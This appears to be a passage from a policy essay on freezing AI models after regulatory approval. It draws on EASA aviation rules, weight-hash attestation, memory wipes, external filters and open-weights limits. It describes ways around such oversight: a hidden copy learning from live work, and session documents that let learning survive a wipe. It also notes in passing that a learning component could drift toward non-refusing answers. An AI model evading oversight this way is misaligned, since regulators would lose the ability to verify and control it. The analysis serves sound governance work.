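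Customers could use the same tools. Barez notes that customers have little information on whether today's model is the one they used yesterday, or how often the developer updates it. If regulators published the approved hashes, a customer's software could request an attestation before sending any work.

Neither method helps much when a system can write whatever it likes to its memory, because the hash changes with every note. An inspector can tell that the memory has changed, but not whether the latest note records a customer's birthday or a way to break into servers. Evaluators have to test the system with its notes attached to find out what it has learned from them. If every session must instead start with an empty memory, the inspector knows the correct hash in advance and the chip can confirm it.

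### The aviation precedent

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already chosen a freeze for AI in safety-related roles. Its non-binding guidance, published in March 2024, covers models frozen at the time of approval, but not models that learn in operation. EASA proposed formal rules in November 2025. It explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that under these rules, learning during operation "is not permitted in certified environments". The proposal in effect combines the batch rule with monitoring. Developers should train their models offline and introduce updates through a documented change process, while organisations monitor the system in service for changes in its performance.

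The agency says its reason is to keep innovation within manageable boundaries and adaptation auditable. The way it assesses machine learning suggests a more specific reason. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Authorities therefore ask how the developer selected, labelled and protected its data. The 2024 guidance also calls for evidence that the developer found and corrected errors in the learning process.

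Suppose a camera-based landing aid kept learning from its images of runways. After a winter of flights to snowy airports, it would have learned from data nobody had checked. The landing aids on two aircraft of the same type might also respond differently to the same approach, depending on where each aircraft had flown.

The rules are not yet final. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA also describes the ban on learning in operation as its position "at this stage". In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow learning in flight, because a developer can train a model by trial and reward and then freeze it.

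A freeze is easier in aviation than in general-purpose AI. EASA would at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical components, and it expects each system to have an operational domain, a description of the conditions in which it is meant to work. A general assistant has no such description. The industry can also wait. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to wait until at least 2035 to approve any system that shares decisions with a pilot.

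The draft guidance goes further than a freeze for artificial general intelligence, which it places "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). An aviation regulator would probably refuse a system close to the capability limit outright, so aviation may be a better precedent for the ban than for the freeze.

The same post mentions "shadow operations", which let a system gather real-world data before approval. CodeBot's developer could adapt this by letting a hidden copy learn from live work while users receive answers only from the approved version, then submitting the copy for approval as the next batch. But a ban on possession, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would also apply to the hidden copy, so evaluators would have to test it while it learns as well as when it is submitted.

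### Fixing some parts and letting others learn

Barez suggests a compromise in which stable components hold a system's safety behaviour and "plastic" components learn from use. This is difficult because current networks don't store safety in a separate place. Barez asserts this without measuring it, but Pacchiardi and colleagues cite cases that support it. Rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often, and training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has made models misbehave in unrelated situations.

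Freezing some of the layers would not be enough. A network's early layers turn a request into hidden states, and its later layers turn those into an answer. If the later layers produce the refusals and are frozen while the early layers keep learning, the early layers may come to represent a harmful request in the same way as a harmless one, and the later layers will answer it. If only the early layers are frozen, the later layers may learn to treat the two requests alike.

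A fixed part is more useful outside the learning network, as a filter that checks requests and answers and can block either. An inspector can hash this filter separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful against things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but to miss new capabilities or catch them too late. A more basic limitation under a superintelligence ban is that adding a filter doesn't bring a system that is above the limit back under it.

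The ban would need the opposite arrangement, in which general ability stays fixed and only a narrow part learns. For example, a frozen model could write *k* candidate answers, and a small learning component could pick one. If each candidate independently has a probability *p* of being right, even a perfect picker succeeds with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 4, this is 76%, so evaluators know before release the most the picker could add on that task. This design might suit Cursor Tab, because a component that can only show or withhold a frozen model's suggestions cannot produce better ones.

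The bound is much less useful for agents that make many choices in a row. Four options at each of ten steps give more than a million possible paths, and a picker that learned to find the best of them could make the whole system far more capable than it appears in tests of single answers. A picker could also weaken safety by learning that users prefer candidates that don't refuse.

### What a freeze makes easier

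If the weights stay fixed and the memory starts empty, the certificate still describes the system people use. A breach is also easier to prove, because a mismatched hash shows that an operator changed the system, regardless of its ability. CodeBot's monthly scores, by contrast, left several months of doubt about when it crossed the limit.

A freeze would also make accidents easier to investigate. Barez points out that when a learning system causes harm, it is hard to tell whether the original training, the later learning or their combination was responsible. If the system were frozen, investigators could rule out later learning and rerun the exact version that caused the harm.

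Some developers might prefer a freeze because it would let them release a product closer to the limit. A frozen product needs a margin only for what the evaluators may have missed, while one that keeps learning also needs room to grow. Frozen systems still need some margin and occasional retests, because better agent software can get more out of the same weights. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, similarly calls in Halldale for aviation AI to be reassessed periodically as technology and operations change, and not only after updates.

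### Which objections defeat the rule

Users would lose some of the benefits of learning. In Barez's example, a CodeBot that finished training in January wouldn't know about a software library released in March. It couldn't learn a team's conventions, and it would repeat a mistake the team had already corrected a hundred times.

The measured loss from freezing weights is small so far. Live training of Composer 1.5 raised the number of edits that users kept by about 2%. Wiping memory could cause a larger loss, since the best system tested by Asawa and colleagues made up a quarter of its missing points by keeping its history. A team can reduce the loss by writing its conventions in a document that CodeBot reads at the start of each session. But such documents also let learning survive a wipe, and a regulator can't close that gap without making the product worse. The objection is right that a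 freeze has a downside, and whether the loss is acceptable depends on how close the system is to the limit.

A freeze can also delay repairs. If somebody discovers a phrase that makes CodeBot write malware, the developer would have to wait for approval before correcting the weights. The regulator should keep the rule but make an exception for such cases. It could allow an emergency fix and test it fully afterwards, or let the developer block the phrase with an outside filter until the fix is approved.

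Developers may respond to a freeze by releasing new versions more often. OpenAI has already replaced a model after one week. Each version would still need its own approval, so frequent releases wouldn't defeat the freeze, but a long queue would put the regulator under pressure to shorten its tests. The regulator could set a minimum interval between versions or charge developers the full cost of testing.

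Open weights raise a more serious objection. People who download a model can alter it on their own hardware, sometimes with a single graphics processor, and inspectors cannot demand an attestation for a computer that nobody has registered. Fan and colleagues expect that improving a model may eventually take a conversation instead of a training run, "open to anyone who can say what goes wrong". A law could forbid such changes, but inspectors would rarely detect them.

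Requiring a system to stop learning after release doesn't work for open weights, because anyone with a copy can train it further. Hosted systems don't have this problem, since only the operator holds the weights. A regulator can't recall open weights after publication, so its best opportunity to act is beforehand, when it would have to assess what a skilled team could turn the model into.

A freeze could cover AI systems that a company's own staff use, such as an agent for its accountants, but not a model still in training, because training consists of changing the weights. To stop the company from developing a superintelligence, a regulator has to restrict the training itself.
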